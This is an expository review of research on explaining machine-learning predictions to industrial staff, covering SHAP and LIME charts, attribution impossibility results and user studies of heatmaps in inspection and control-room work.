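So far the inputs have been plain sensor readings, but many models use quantities that developers calculate from them. A lag is an earlier value of the same measurement, such as the temperature an hour ago. Kurtosis measures how much of a signal's variation comes from rare, extreme values, and developers use it on vibration data because a damaged bearing can produce sharp spikes.

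In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. Its nine inputs are the household's consumption in each of the previous seven weeks, the week number, and the number of public holidays. A SHAP explanation of one forecast may therefore give a score to consumption four weeks earlier. Lukassen and colleagues note that people need some fluency in statistics to interpret SHAP scores, especially those for inputs from earlier weeks.

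Scores for lagged readings can also have confusing signs. A pump model may detect rising temperature by subtracting the reading from an hour ago from the current one. If the bearing has been hot all day, the current temperature gets a positive score and the earlier one a negative score, which can look as if the earlier heat was a good sign. The calculation is correct because the model responds to rising temperature, and this temperature is steady. But a technician can't do anything about an earlier reading, and can't check kurtosis with a vibration meter that displays only the overall level.

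Ribeiro and colleagues recognised that the inputs in an explanation may have to differ from those in the model. For images, LIME scores patches of similar pixels rather than single pixels. For a pump, software could group everything derived from one sensor and compute a single score for the group. The technician would then see "vibration sensor, motor end" in place of a dozen statistics. *Shapley Values* also suggests grouping correlated inputs, so this would help with that problem too. A developer who suspects a mistake in the kurtosis calculation would still need the separate scores.

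### What the scores can reveal about the model

A sensible baseline and plain sensor names may not be enough if people want to use the scores to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether a slightly cooler bearing would lower the predicted risk, or whether the output depends on the temperature at all near the current reading. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for a wide range of models, using SHAP scores to answer such questions is no more reliable than random guessing.

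The theorem covers methods with two properties. Completeness means the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. Linearity means if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along the path from the baseline to the actual readings.

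The theorem applies only when the input can vary continuously around its current value and the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood. A single training record outside it can be enough to meet the baseline condition. The model type must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the current reading with simple bends elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models aren't.

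A user who relies on the scores to choose between two possible behaviours can make two kinds of mistake, one for each behaviour. Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the user gets each one right. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss gets 0.5 on both rates, which already reaches this limit, so improving one rate means losing at least as much on the other.

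A model with temperature as its only input shows why. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.10 at the baseline of 50 °C and 0.60 at the current reading of 80 °C. By completeness, the temperature score must be 0.50, the difference between the two predictions. In one model, the risk climbs steadily from 50 to 80 °C and beyond. In another, it peaks at 0.70 at 75 °C and is falling at 80 °C, perhaps because operators had usually stopped pumps that hot before they could fail. Cooling the bearing by three degrees lowers the predicted risk in the first model and raises it in the second, but the score is 0.50 in both. Models with more inputs can differ in even more ways and still have the same scores.

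This is a worst-case result, because the rates must hold for every model of the given type. Models trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five sets of tabular data and three of images. They trained ten neural networks on each, took 20 test cases, and varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range to see how the model's output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The tabular data covered subjects such as wine, credit and abalone, and none came from industrial machines, so the same error rates may not apply to a pump.

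Günther and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for decision trees. If the trees can be arbitrarily deep, the SHAP scores for one prediction reveal nothing more about the model's outputs on other cases. If the depth is limited and the user knows the limit, the scores do reveal something about those outputs. This helps a developer, who can set the limit, more than a technician.

#### Narrower questions

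The scores still correctly show how Shapley's rule divides the difference between this output and the reference output. Günther and colleagues consider such explanations a helpful heuristic for exploring data and debugging code, but see a problem in high-risk uses, where people expect to draw reliable conclusions. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) is stricter and advises against Shapley scores except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

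Choosing which sensor to look at first may be one of those settings. Cummins and colleagues describe PredMaX, a predictive maintenance system whose developers used Integrated Gradients to identify the sensor channels relevant to a malfunctioning machine part. The theorem covers this method, but choosing a sensor doesn't require predicting what the model would do with other readings. Someone can check the suggested sensor, and a poor suggestion may waste only a few minutes.

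A more direct way to answer questions about change is to change the input and run the model again. In the two-sensor example, one extra run with normal temperature gives 0.30, which answers the question. *Shapley Values* recommends pairing the scores with a plot that varies one input while the others stay fixed. The number of runs needed rises quickly when many inputs can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that checking whether a model responds to any of ten inputs could take about 20,000 runs, for a model whose output can't change too abruptly. A computer can do that for a small pump model, though perhaps not before the operator has to respond to the alarm.

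### What a technician still has to find out

The scores of 0.30 and 0.20 leave a technician with much the same gaps as the bare words "high vibration":

- Location: if the model receives only an average of several vibration sensors, no attribution can recover the place.
- Normal range: the 0.30 is a share of predicted risk, not a vibration level. A reading within the manufacturer's limits can get a high score, and one far outside them can get a low score if it has little effect on the model's output.
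- Urgency: the forecast of a failure within a day comes from the model's output, and the scores only divide it up.
- Cause: whatever produced the two readings, the same readings give the same scores.
- Action: the scores don't include anything to tighten, replace or measure. Nor does the extra model run, since a fan aimed at the bearing housing might cut the predicted risk to 0.30 while the bearing continued to wear.

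## Charts of sensor weights and how people read them

Software usually displays scores such as the pump's 0.30 and 0.20 as bars. In a SHAP waterfall chart, the bars start at the reference risk of 0.10. The temperature bar runs from 0.10 to 0.30, and the vibration bar above it runs from 0.30 to the predicted risk of 0.60. Red bars show readings that raise the prediction, and blue bars show readings that lower it. A SHAP force plot places the same bars end to end on a single line, with the red ones to the left of the predicted value and the blue ones to the right.

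LIME's bars extend to either side of a centre line, one side for each possible output. A bar's label is often a condition, such as "vibration > 6.8", because LIME can sort readings into ranges and give a weight to the range. The standard display also includes the predicted probabilities and a table of the actual readings.

*LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) describes such plots as made for developers and data scientists, and some of their conventions could confuse plant staff. Red often marks an alarm on control-room screens, so a technician could think a red bar means that a reading is outside its limits, when it only means that the reading raised the prediction.

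### Sums, scales and ranges

In *Why model why?*, Dieber and Kirrane (2020) showed LIME charts for a rain forecast to six people who had never worked with explanation tools. All six struggled with the central bars, whose numbers did not seem to add up. On one chart, afternoon humidity had a weight of 0.31, although the predicted probability of rain was only 0.21. LIME's weights don't have to add up to the model's output, but nothing on the chart explained that. Only one of the six could tell why the model had made its prediction.

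The interviewer then briefly explained each part of the display and showed a second chart. The participants' average rating of their own ability to interpret the chart rose from 3.66 to 7.66 out of 10. Five of them wanted a legend, titles or a few words of explanation on the chart itself. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) found that legal experts also had trouble understanding SHAP and other explanations of a credit decision.

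Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, asked questions that had right and wrong answers. Their 46 participants all had some background in data science, but 34 had no experience with explanation tools. Twenty-four saw LIME charts and 22 saw SHAP charts for a model that sorted Boston homes into three price classes. In a pilot, people had answered from what they already knew about topics such as crime rates and house prices, so the researchers renamed the five inputs F1 to F5. The new names made the study a cleaner test of the charts, but they also kept participants from using the kind of knowledge a technician would have about a pump.

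Average comprehension scores did not differ significantly between SHAP (13.73) and LIME (11.42), but the two groups had different complaints. The SHAP software drew long bars even when every input had contributed little, and eight participants said that the changing scales had misled them. An operator who ignored the numbers on the axis could see bars of the same length for a pump with a predicted risk of 0.12 and one with a risk of 0.60.

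The ranges in LIME's explanations puzzled users. One home was classed as low-price because F1 was between 0.26 and 0.36, another because F1 was below 0.26, and users weren't told where these limits came from or why they varied. LIME generates the cut-offs automatically, so a label such as "vibration > 6.8" may not match the manufacturer's limit, though a technician could easily assume it does. The ranges helped somewhat with questions about F1 alone, where LIME users predicted the model's output correctly more often than SHAP users, who had trouble finding a threshold.

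SHAP users also did worse when the model was less certain. Their score fell from 8.18 on a confident prediction to 5.55 on one near the boundary between two classes. If the same happens in a plant, operators will find the chart hardest to read for borderline alarms, which are the ones they most need help with.

About three quarters of the participants said the charts did not give them enough information to judge a new case. Jalali and colleagues then added explained examples of homes the model had misclassified, along with similar homes it had classified correctly. The number of participants who recognised both a home's true class and the model's wrong output rose from 4 to 15 with LIME and from 7 to 12 with SHAP. Some of this improvement may come from practice, because the participants answered the same questions about the same homes twice. But the result is still a good reason to show a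 past false alarm beside a current one.

#### Reading too much into a correct chart

A person can read every bar in a chart correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who sees that a patient's age of 43 has a SHAP score of −0.22. The doctor might assume that similar patients have similar scores, that the score rises steadily with age, or that it reflects a real-world cause, but none of these is necessarily true.

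The pump shows how the first assumption can fail. With both readings high, vibration scored 0.30. If the temperature returned to normal and the vibration stayed the same, the vibration score would fall to 0.20, because the extra risk from the combination would be gone. Someone comparing the two charts might think the vibration had improved.

The choice of method can change the chart too. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series*, Saluja, Malhi and colleagues (2021) used LIME and SHAP to explain the same forecast of a consultancy's sales. Only three of the top five inputs matched. LIME ranked the hours that sales staff spent in meetings first, with a strong negative effect, while SHAP ranked meetings about top clients first and gave all five of its inputs positive effects. In a factory, a technician could end up checking a different sensor depending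 on which method produced the chart.

### Whether people know that they have misread a chart

Saluja and colleagues asked 60 participants to judge their own understanding. People who saw LIME charts said the explanation helped in 86 of 200 cases, and people who saw SHAP charts said so in 82, both fewer than half. Participants who saw no explanation said they understood the prediction in only seven of 200 cases. However, the groups answered differently worded questions, so the gap may overstate the benefit of the charts.

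Such judgements are a poor guide to actual understanding. Jalali and colleagues asked 20 participants which of two sets of questions they had found harder. Fifteen said the first set and felt more comfortable with the second, but none of them answered the second set correctly. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), a much larger online study of mostly non-expert participants, found a correlation of only 0.33 between how well people thought they understood a model and how well they did on the questions, so perceived understanding accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in scores.

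In that study, 438 people answered questions about seven loan decisions, each person using one of six kinds of chart. The researchers gave all the charts the same contribution values as far as they could, so differences in the results came mainly from the presentation. LIME users had the highest average comprehension score, at 41.2, followed by users of SHAP waterfall charts (39.7) and force plots (38.7). The average was 23.9 for a chart that plots how the output changes as one input varies.

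*Shapley Values* recommends showing the scores with a plot of what would happen if an input changed. None of the questions behind this last result asked about that, so the result is weaker evidence against the plot than it looks. The questions asked what the model had decided, which input mattered most and which inputs pushed the decision one way or the other, and a bar chart displays those answers directly.

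People who understood the loan model better tended to trust it less. The model favoured men, and participants who read the charts well were more likely to notice, so their lower trust was sensible. So if a plant judged its charts by how much operators trusted the alarms, it could choose the chart that best hid a fault in the model.

More recent work still relies heavily on ratings. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that lets people train and explain models without programming. Ten novices and ten machine learning experts carried out five tasks with its explanations. All 20 generated and analysed a ranking of the inputs for the model as a whole. Sixteen did the same with SHAP scores for a single prediction, the lowest success rate of the five tasks.

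On a satisfaction questionnaire, the median participant strongly agreed that the explanations were useful and accurate. The answers were reasonably consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how closely a questionnaire's items vary together) of 0.74. Researchers usually look for at least 0.7, and a separate trust questionnaire reached only 0.60. Novices trusted the system more readily than experts and tended to rate the explanations higher, though the difference in ratings was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.082). Abarca and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved confidence, but their study had no comparison group without explanations.

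The study adds to the earlier ones because its participants had to produce the explanations themselves and work through three kinds. For plant staff, the novices' higher trust is as worrying as it is encouraging, since novices were probably the least able to tell whether an explanation was accurate. Adding text has a similar effect on ratings. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), laypeople found a SHAP chart easier to understand with tailored text beside it.

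### An experiment with hydraulic equipment

Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021) report the experiment closest to maintenance work in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*. They recruited 24 chemical engineering students at the University of Toronto, ten of whom had worked in process operations. The students judged whether a valve, a pump or a cooler in a hydraulic system was working normally, had a minor malfunction or had failed. A decision aid suggested an answer each time.

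Each student worked through 48 trials over two days, 12 with each of four displays. The plain display had a process diagram showing the sensors, graphs of sensor readings over 12 hours, and a table of thresholds with the probability of each state. The other three added a bar chart of feature weights, the if-then rules behind the suggestion, or both. The aid was wrong in eight trials, two with each display.

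The researchers based these errors on the practices of an imaginary company. In four trials the aid used an input outside the five the company had approved for that component. In the other four it gave too much weight to a calculated value, such as cooling efficiency, that was too close to its threshold to be reliable. The weights chart should have been well suited to exposing both kinds of error, since it listed each input and its weight.

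The table compares each explanation with the plain display. An odds ratio divides the odds of a correct response with the explanation by the odds without it, so a value above 1 means students did better with the explanation. If students were right 80% of the time with the plain display, a ratio of 1.52 would mean they were right about 86% of the time with the explanation. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanation had no effect.

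| Correct response | Feature weights | Decision rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the component's state | 1.52 (0.06) | 0.96 (0.88) | 1.23 (0.33) |
| Following the aid when it was right | 1.61 (0.07) | 0.88 (0.60) | 1.19 (0.48) |
| Rejecting the aid when it was wrong | 1.43 (0.42) | 1.30 (0.55) | 1.43 (0.42) |

The paper prints the underlying coefficient, 0.17, instead of the converted value, 1.19. None of the differences was significant at the usual 0.05 level, and neither were the changes in trust (p = 0.73), workload (p = 0.75) or response time (p = 0.53). For confidence, the paper reports p = 0.66, but the test statistic implies about 0.06, which is also above 0.05.

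Rajabiyazdi and colleagues report no evidence for the common belief that showing an aid's reasoning improves performance. This is a fair reading, but their results don't show that the weights had no effect. With 24 students and two wrong suggestions per display, each display had only 48 chances for a correct rejection. The weights chart had an odds ratio of 1.43, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 3.4. The chart might have made wrong suggestions much easier to reject, or somewhat harder.

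The task may also have made the explanations largely unnecessary. The researchers had trained the students to read five values from the graphs, look up the probabilities in the table and average them. Anyone who did this could reach the company's preferred answer without looking at the weights, but a technician working on a real pump rarely has such a table.

Simplifying the model may also have affected the results. The original random forest used 68 inputs, including statistics such as kurtosis. The researchers kept only five average readings per component, which removed the inputs that people find hardest to interpret. They calculated the weights and suggestions themselves, partly from how far each reading lay beyond its threshold. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues suggest that explanations might have helped more without these restrictions, but a chart with 68 inputs would have been harder to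 read.

The students judged a component's condition but did not have to find its cause. A doctoral dissertation from May 2026 used a driving simulator in which a preset fault made the vehicle start to break down, and drivers had to identify the fault with help from a random forest. They received an explanation as a graph, as text or as both, or no explanation. The experiment measured accuracy, confidence, satisfaction and how fast drivers completed the mission while keeping the vehicle in working order. The public abstract gives no results.

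### Changes to the chart

Some improvements follow directly from the misreadings. Jalali and colleagues recommend fixed scales, so that bars of the same length mean the same thing in every case. They based this on participants' complaints and did not test a redesigned chart. There is better evidence for printing the contributions as numbers. In a controlled experiment reported in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, participants understood a chart better when it showed the contributions explicitly than when they had to infer them. The participants were judging loans, but printed numbers would probably also help people who read charts about machines.

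#### Units

A SHAP score has the same unit as the model's output. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (Darm, Alpturk and colleagues, 2026) explains recommended settings for rolls that crush ore, so its scores for pressure are in bar, a unit an operator can make sense of. In one case, a request for a coarser product accounted for a reduction of about 3.5 bar, and coarser incoming ore offset about 0.5 bar of it. The pump's 0.30 can't be converted in this way, so the screen needs to show the vibration reading separately, in millimetres per second.

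People do not always want physical units, however. Two process engineers and a specialist in the rolls commented on Darm and colleagues' explanations. They preferred "73% of max speed" to the raw figure, and 165 bar to 166.8 bar. They also skipped the detailed breakdown and looked for the recommendation. This was informal feedback from three people, but it suggests using the units staff already use.

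#### Normal ranges and trends

*XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, by Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, gives more detail on the German power plant dashboard in the EXPLAIN Project's guidebook. In September 2023 the researchers presented the dashboard to operators at a training centre and interviewed five of them for about 15 minutes each. Of the sensor rankings, the five operators liked a ring-shaped chart best, and all of them gave it their highest rating. Most also rated the comparison of actual and normal trends "absolutely helpful".

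As on the Porto metro, a neural network reconstructed the sensor readings, and each sensor's share of the ring chart came from the difference between its reconstructed and actual readings. A large share therefore meant that the sensor was behaving unusually, whereas a large SHAP score means only that a reading moved the prediction. The reconstructed readings also served as the normal trend.

These opinions come from people who do the work, so they are more relevant than ratings from students. But Dix and colleagues did not measure whether the dashboard helped anyone recognise a false alarm or find a fault faster.

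In *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance*, Walker, Lin and colleagues (2024) at Idaho National Laboratory describe an interface they developed for circulating-water pumps at nuclear plants, which closely resemble the pump in this report. It shows the importance of each input alongside a graph of where the current value falls among past values. It also connects trends to the operating logs, because a sudden change may only mean that someone switched a pump off. Walker and colleagues revised the interface after consulting plant staff and other specialists. *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams* proposes a similar dashboard for the Porto metro, which shows the value and status of each important input and plots normal and abnormal behaviour.

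*Why did the prediction change?* (Wang, 2024) proposes showing how readings, contributions and predictions change over time, for models that predict brake-pad failures in wind turbines. This would help a technician tell a slow rise from a sudden jump. The trend in readings should probably be more prominent than the trend in contributions, because the pump's vibration score can fall from 0.30 to 0.20 while the vibration stays the same.

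#### Where the sensor is

Grouping sensors by component and marking them on a plant diagram would give the technician a place to start. Dix and colleagues' operators first chose a section of the plant and then saw which of its sensors had contributed. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues put a process diagram, trend graphs and thresholds on every display, so their experiment can't show whether any of these helped. It also did not test highlighting the highest-weighted sensors on the diagram, which remains a sensible proposal for now.

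Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023) call for continuous evaluation of explanation interfaces after deployment in *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring*. In their example, engineers and analysts decide whether a possible brake-pad failure justifies an expensive visit to the turbine. A company could compare two formats during normal work by giving some teams a bar chart of sensor weights and others a marked diagram, then counting the visits that found nothing wrong and the failures that nobody had gone to inspect.

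## Heatmaps in inspection and control work

A heatmap marks a place on an image, so the reader can look there and decide what it shows, which a bar labelled "vibration" on a chart doesn't allow. This may be why some of the best evidence that explanations help industrial staff involves a heatmap. In many other experiments, though, heatmaps made no difference or led people to make more mistakes. A plausible explanation is that heatmaps help when they point to something the worker can see and judge.

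### Circuit boards at Siemens

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Workers looked at 200 photographs of printed circuit boards and approved or rejected each one, a task they knew from their normal work. Twenty-eight of the boards had a defect, such as a missing or wrong component. The workers had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per board. Fifty-six people took part, the entire workforce available in one shift. The analysis covers 48 of them, because six ran out of time and the researchers excluded two who had approved every board.

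Every worker saw the board next to a photograph of a faultless one, along with a quality score from 0 to 100. A score below 90 meant a defect was likely, and the researchers warned the workers that the software could make mistakes. Of the 48 workers, 26 were randomly assigned to see a heatmap as well.

The software had learned only from photographs of faultless boards, 50 for each of four board types. It compared each new photograph with these using the structural similarity index, a standard measure that compares patterns of brightness and contrast instead of single pixels. It then rescaled the result to give the quality score. Senoner and colleagues explain in their supplement that the software made the heatmap by measuring the difference at each point of the image. It coloured a point blue if it looked like the same point on a faultless board, and yellow to red if it did not. It then laid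 the partly transparent colours over the photograph.

A red patch on this heatmap means that part of the board looks different from a good one. The patch shows an anomaly score rather than an attribution, so a worker can check it against the reference photograph without knowing anything about the model.

Senoner and colleagues measured performance mainly by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faultless boards that a worker approved and the share of defective boards that they rejected. Someone who approved everything would judge 86% of these boards correctly but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%. Workers who saw only the score reached 88.6%, and workers who also saw the heatmap reached 96.3%, a difference of 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Workers with heatmaps also found more of the defects (93.0% against 82.0%) and took about the same time,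 roughly five seconds per board.

The software alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Workers who saw only the score did much worse. Those who also saw the heatmap did slightly better than the software on average, and 19 of those 26 workers beat it. The heatmap's main effect was to reduce how often workers overruled correct predictions. The software correctly classified 195 of the 200 boards. Workers without a heatmap wrongly overruled about 13 of those predictions each, compared with about three for workers with one.

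The heatmap also helped workers catch wrong predictions. They overruled 96.9% of these with heatmaps (126 of 130) and 86.4% without (95 of 110), a difference that was also statistically significant (p = 0.007). Reducing both under-reliance and over-reliance is valuable, but the evidence on over-reliance is thin. The software made only five mistakes, flagging three sound boards and passing two defective ones, and every worker saw the same five, so the result might have been different with other boards.

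The researchers repeated the task with people recruited online who had no experience of the work. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points and the share of defects they found by 11.3 points, nearly the same gains as in the factory. This fits the idea that the heatmap pointed to something anyone could judge, since an untrained person can often see that a component is missing by comparing the board with a good one.

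About 14% of the boards in each group were defective, more than these workers would normally see. The researchers treated every defective board as scrap, so workers only had to decide whether to reject a board, not name the fault or choose a repair. A heatmap shows where to look, which is only part of what the circuit board inspectors in the EXPLAIN Project had asked for.

### Chest X-rays

Senoner and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 113 radiologists in the United States. Each looked at 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lung lesion. All the radiologists saw a score from 0 to 100, and 52 of them also saw a heatmap.

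| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Time per image | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | 10.7 s | 10.3 s |

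The radiologists' balanced accuracy rose by 4.7 points (confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3), but they found no more lesions. All of the gain came from X-rays without a lesion. The published averages imply that they correctly cleared about 68% of these without the heatmap and about 77% with it.

The factory workers followed more of the right predictions and fewer of the wrong ones, while the radiologists followed more of both. The heatmap seems to have made the radiologists agree with the software more often without making them better at telling when to agree. Their accuracy still improved, because the software was right on 45 of the 50 images. They had only five wrong predictions to overrule, so the drop from 57.7% to 50.8% in how often they did so may be due to chance. If each decision were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in ten. Even so, these figures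 provide no evidence that the heatmap helped radiologists catch the software's mistakes.

The results probably differed partly because the colours meant different things. The X-ray software was a neural network trained on more than 224,000 images to recognise ten findings. Its heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, a widely used attribution method that colours the areas of an image that most affected the network's output. A red patch on an X-ray therefore marks an area that influenced the output, which may not look abnormal. The radiologists also had no healthy reference image for comparison.

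The radiologists' task also required more judgment. A worker who looks in the right place can easily see that a component is missing, but a radiologist who looks at the right part of a lung still has to decide whether a faint shadow is a lesion. The radiology software was also less accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 82.2%, and it missed two of the seven images with lesions. Radiologists in both groups found a larger share of the lesions than the software did, so they had less to gain from it.

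Senoner and colleagues did not test these explanations against each other, and the experiments differ in all these respects at once. They attribute the unchanged detection rate to caution, since missing a lesion is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

They did check whether the choice of heatmap method mattered by comparing Grad-CAM with two other methods on the eight X-rays in which the software reported a lesion. The average correlation was 0.92 with one and 0.63 with the other. They call the heatmaps similar, but with a correlation of 0.63 the brightest patch could still be in a different place, so a heatmap can mark the wrong area even when the prediction is correct.

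### When the highlight is in the wrong place

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports two experiments set in an imaginary chocolate factory. In each, 30 people from a university's participant pool had five seconds per image to decide whether any of the 81 chocolate bars in a mould was faulty. Before each image, a message showed whether the software had classified the chocolate as faulty or okay. In half of the experiment, a red frame also marked the supposed fault whenever the message was "faulty", but the researchers had deliberately misplaced some of these frames.

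The researchers wrote the messages and placed the frames themselves, which let them control each kind of error. In 10% of the trials the software missed a fault, in 10% it flagged a fault-free mould, and in another 10% it correctly reported a fault but framed an intact bar. The first experiment used six types of fault, from air bubbles to hairs, and the second used only fractures, the hardest type to see.

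The table shows how often people gave the wrong answer.

| What the software did | Experiment 1, message only | Experiment 1, message and frame | Experiment 2, message only | Experiment 2, message and frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a fault and framed it | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Reported a fault but framed an intact bar | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed a fault | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
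| Passed a sound mould | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Flagged a sound mould | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

The frame made a significant difference only in the top two rows. A correctly placed frame nearly eliminated errors in the harder experiment, but people missed more than half of the faults when the frame was around an intact bar. Many seem to have looked at the framed bar, seen nothing wrong with it and concluded that the software was mistaken. The software's prediction was correct, so the bad explanation had caused under-reliance.

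Eye tracking supports this reading. When the frame was misplaced in the second experiment, people searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds and looked at the real fault in 54% of trials, compared with 2.6 seconds and 75% when there was no frame. Few people gave up searching altogether, and the amount of searching varied gradually from person to person.

The same habit helped them when the mould was sound. They saw that the framed bar was intact and correctly approved the mould. In the second experiment, this took them 3.1 seconds instead of 4.1, with no increase in errors.

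People could see and judge the intact bar, and they judged it correctly, but they drew the wrong conclusion about the other 80 bars. The simple account of when heatmaps help therefore needs to add that inspectors must know a highlight with no defect in it doesn't mean the rest of the product is free of defects. Müller and colleagues consider telling users more about such limits, but they also suspect that people were saving effort, because searching a whole mould is hard work. If so, training alone may not solve the problem.

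Across all trials, the frames still cut errors from 14.3% to 8.7% in the first experiment and from 24.3% to 12.5% in the second. At the error rates in the table, frames would do more harm than good only if they were misplaced on more than half of the faults the software catches. People would probably treat frames differently if they failed that often. Still, the calculation suggests a plant need not reject highlights just because some are wrong. It should measure how often they land on the actual defect, separately from how often the software's verdict is right.

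In the experiment, unlike in a real chocolate factory, two thirds of the moulds had a fault, the participants were not inspectors, and any deviation in the chocolate counted as a fault. In luggage screening or mammography, an odd shape may be harmless, and false alarms did more damage in earlier studies of those tasks. Müller and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing between finding a deviation and deciding what it is. Their participants mostly had to find it. In a related experiment they describe, with several faults in one mould, a few participants stopped looking for other faults once the software had highlighted one.

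### Sixty-eight user studies

Harm like that from misplaced frames has appeared in other studies. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, heatmaps that show the parts of an image a neural network relied on. Forty-seven compared people with and without such a map. Of these, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. The counts add up to more than 47 because a study could find different effects in different conditions, and they don't show how large the effects were. Still, the results are somewhat more encouraging than those of two earlier reviews that covered explanations of all types and found no gain over a prediction alone.

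How much heatmaps helped depended heavily on the task. In some studies people judged the model, for example by predicting its output or deciding whether it had a bias, and in others they judged the image, as an inspector does. Heatmaps helped most consistently with finding bugs and biases, which is a developer's work. If a model that inspects photographs of the pump's seal reacted mainly to a sticker on the casing, a heatmap could reveal this. The developer would then correct the model, and the technician would have nothing to repair.

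Maps rarely helped people judge images. Everyday objects were too easy for a map to make a difference, but maps did not help more with harder images. In one study, people estimated the age of a face. They probably already knew to look at the wrinkles, and a map over the wrinkles could not show how many years to add. Medical experts were usually no more accurate with maps, and neither were experts looking for mines in sonar images. Müller concludes that maps can help when people need to know where something is, but otherwise seem to be of limited use.

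In the studies where people judged images, heatmaps helped only when the software was right. This is a serious weakness for an inspector, because the maps do not help with the predictions that most need correcting. The Siemens results were better, since the workers also overruled more of the wrong predictions. The difference may lie in the type of heatmap. Müller's review included only attribution methods for neural networks, whereas the Siemens heatmap showed differences from a good board. The review also contains hardly any evidence from industry. Only six of its 68 studies involved experts in the subject of the images, and the specialist images were medical scans, sonar pictures and chess positions.

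Training is one promising use of heatmaps. Novices who were shown heatmaps of the features that separate two similar kinds of object classified new images more accurately afterwards. A plant could try the same with new inspectors, using images with confirmed defects.

These results suggest that a heatmap might help more with the pump's seal than with its bearings. If it marks a damp patch on a photograph of the seal, a technician can go and check whether the seal is leaking. On a thermal image of the bearing housing, it could show which end is hot, but a worn bearing and a badly greased one can both run hot, so the technician would still have to diagnose the fault.

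### Flight paths in green and red

Control room operators rarely have a photograph of the problem, but designers can draw a heatmap over other displays. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) tested such a heatmap with 21 people at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. Eleven were experts, mostly instructors, with an average of 15 years' operational experience. The other ten were students near the end of their training.

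The software used a genetic algorithm to look for ways to keep aircraft apart. This kind of algorithm generates many candidate solutions, keeps mostly the better ones, and alters and combines them to produce new ones. The software compared the candidates by how long any conflict lasted, how long the routes were and how many turns they required. The plain display showed the best solution, with the instructions to give each aircraft. The heatmap display also showed the routes the algorithm had tried. Green areas showed where an aircraft could go and stay more than seven nautical miles from the others, and red areas showed where it would come closer.

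These colours represent options, not the software's evidence or a departure from normal. A controller who would rather turn an aircraft left than right can see whether the left turn is safe. This information is closer to the operator's decision than a map of what influenced the software. The heatmap also meets the condition that people can judge what it shows, at least in principle, because controllers know what a safe distance is.

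Cartocci and colleagues mainly measured mental effort and attitudes. They recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes and calculated a workload index from two types of brain wave. Each participant used both displays. The index was lower with the heatmap (p = 0.034), but the choice of display accounted for less than 2% of its variation. Participants were also more willing to use the software with the heatmap, though this result was barely significant (p = 0.048). They did not expect the heatmap to improve their work more than the plain display would (p = 0.62). A second measure from the brain recordings, meant to capture acceptance, showed no significant difference.

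The interviews were less favourable to the heatmap. Experts ultimately preferred the plain display and worried that the coloured areas would clutter the screen and hide critical information. Students were more open to the heatmap. Both groups thought it most useful to call up such tools on demand in busy or complex situations, as did the power plant operators in the EXPLAIN Project. Participants also saw more value in the heatmap for training and planning, when there is time to study it.

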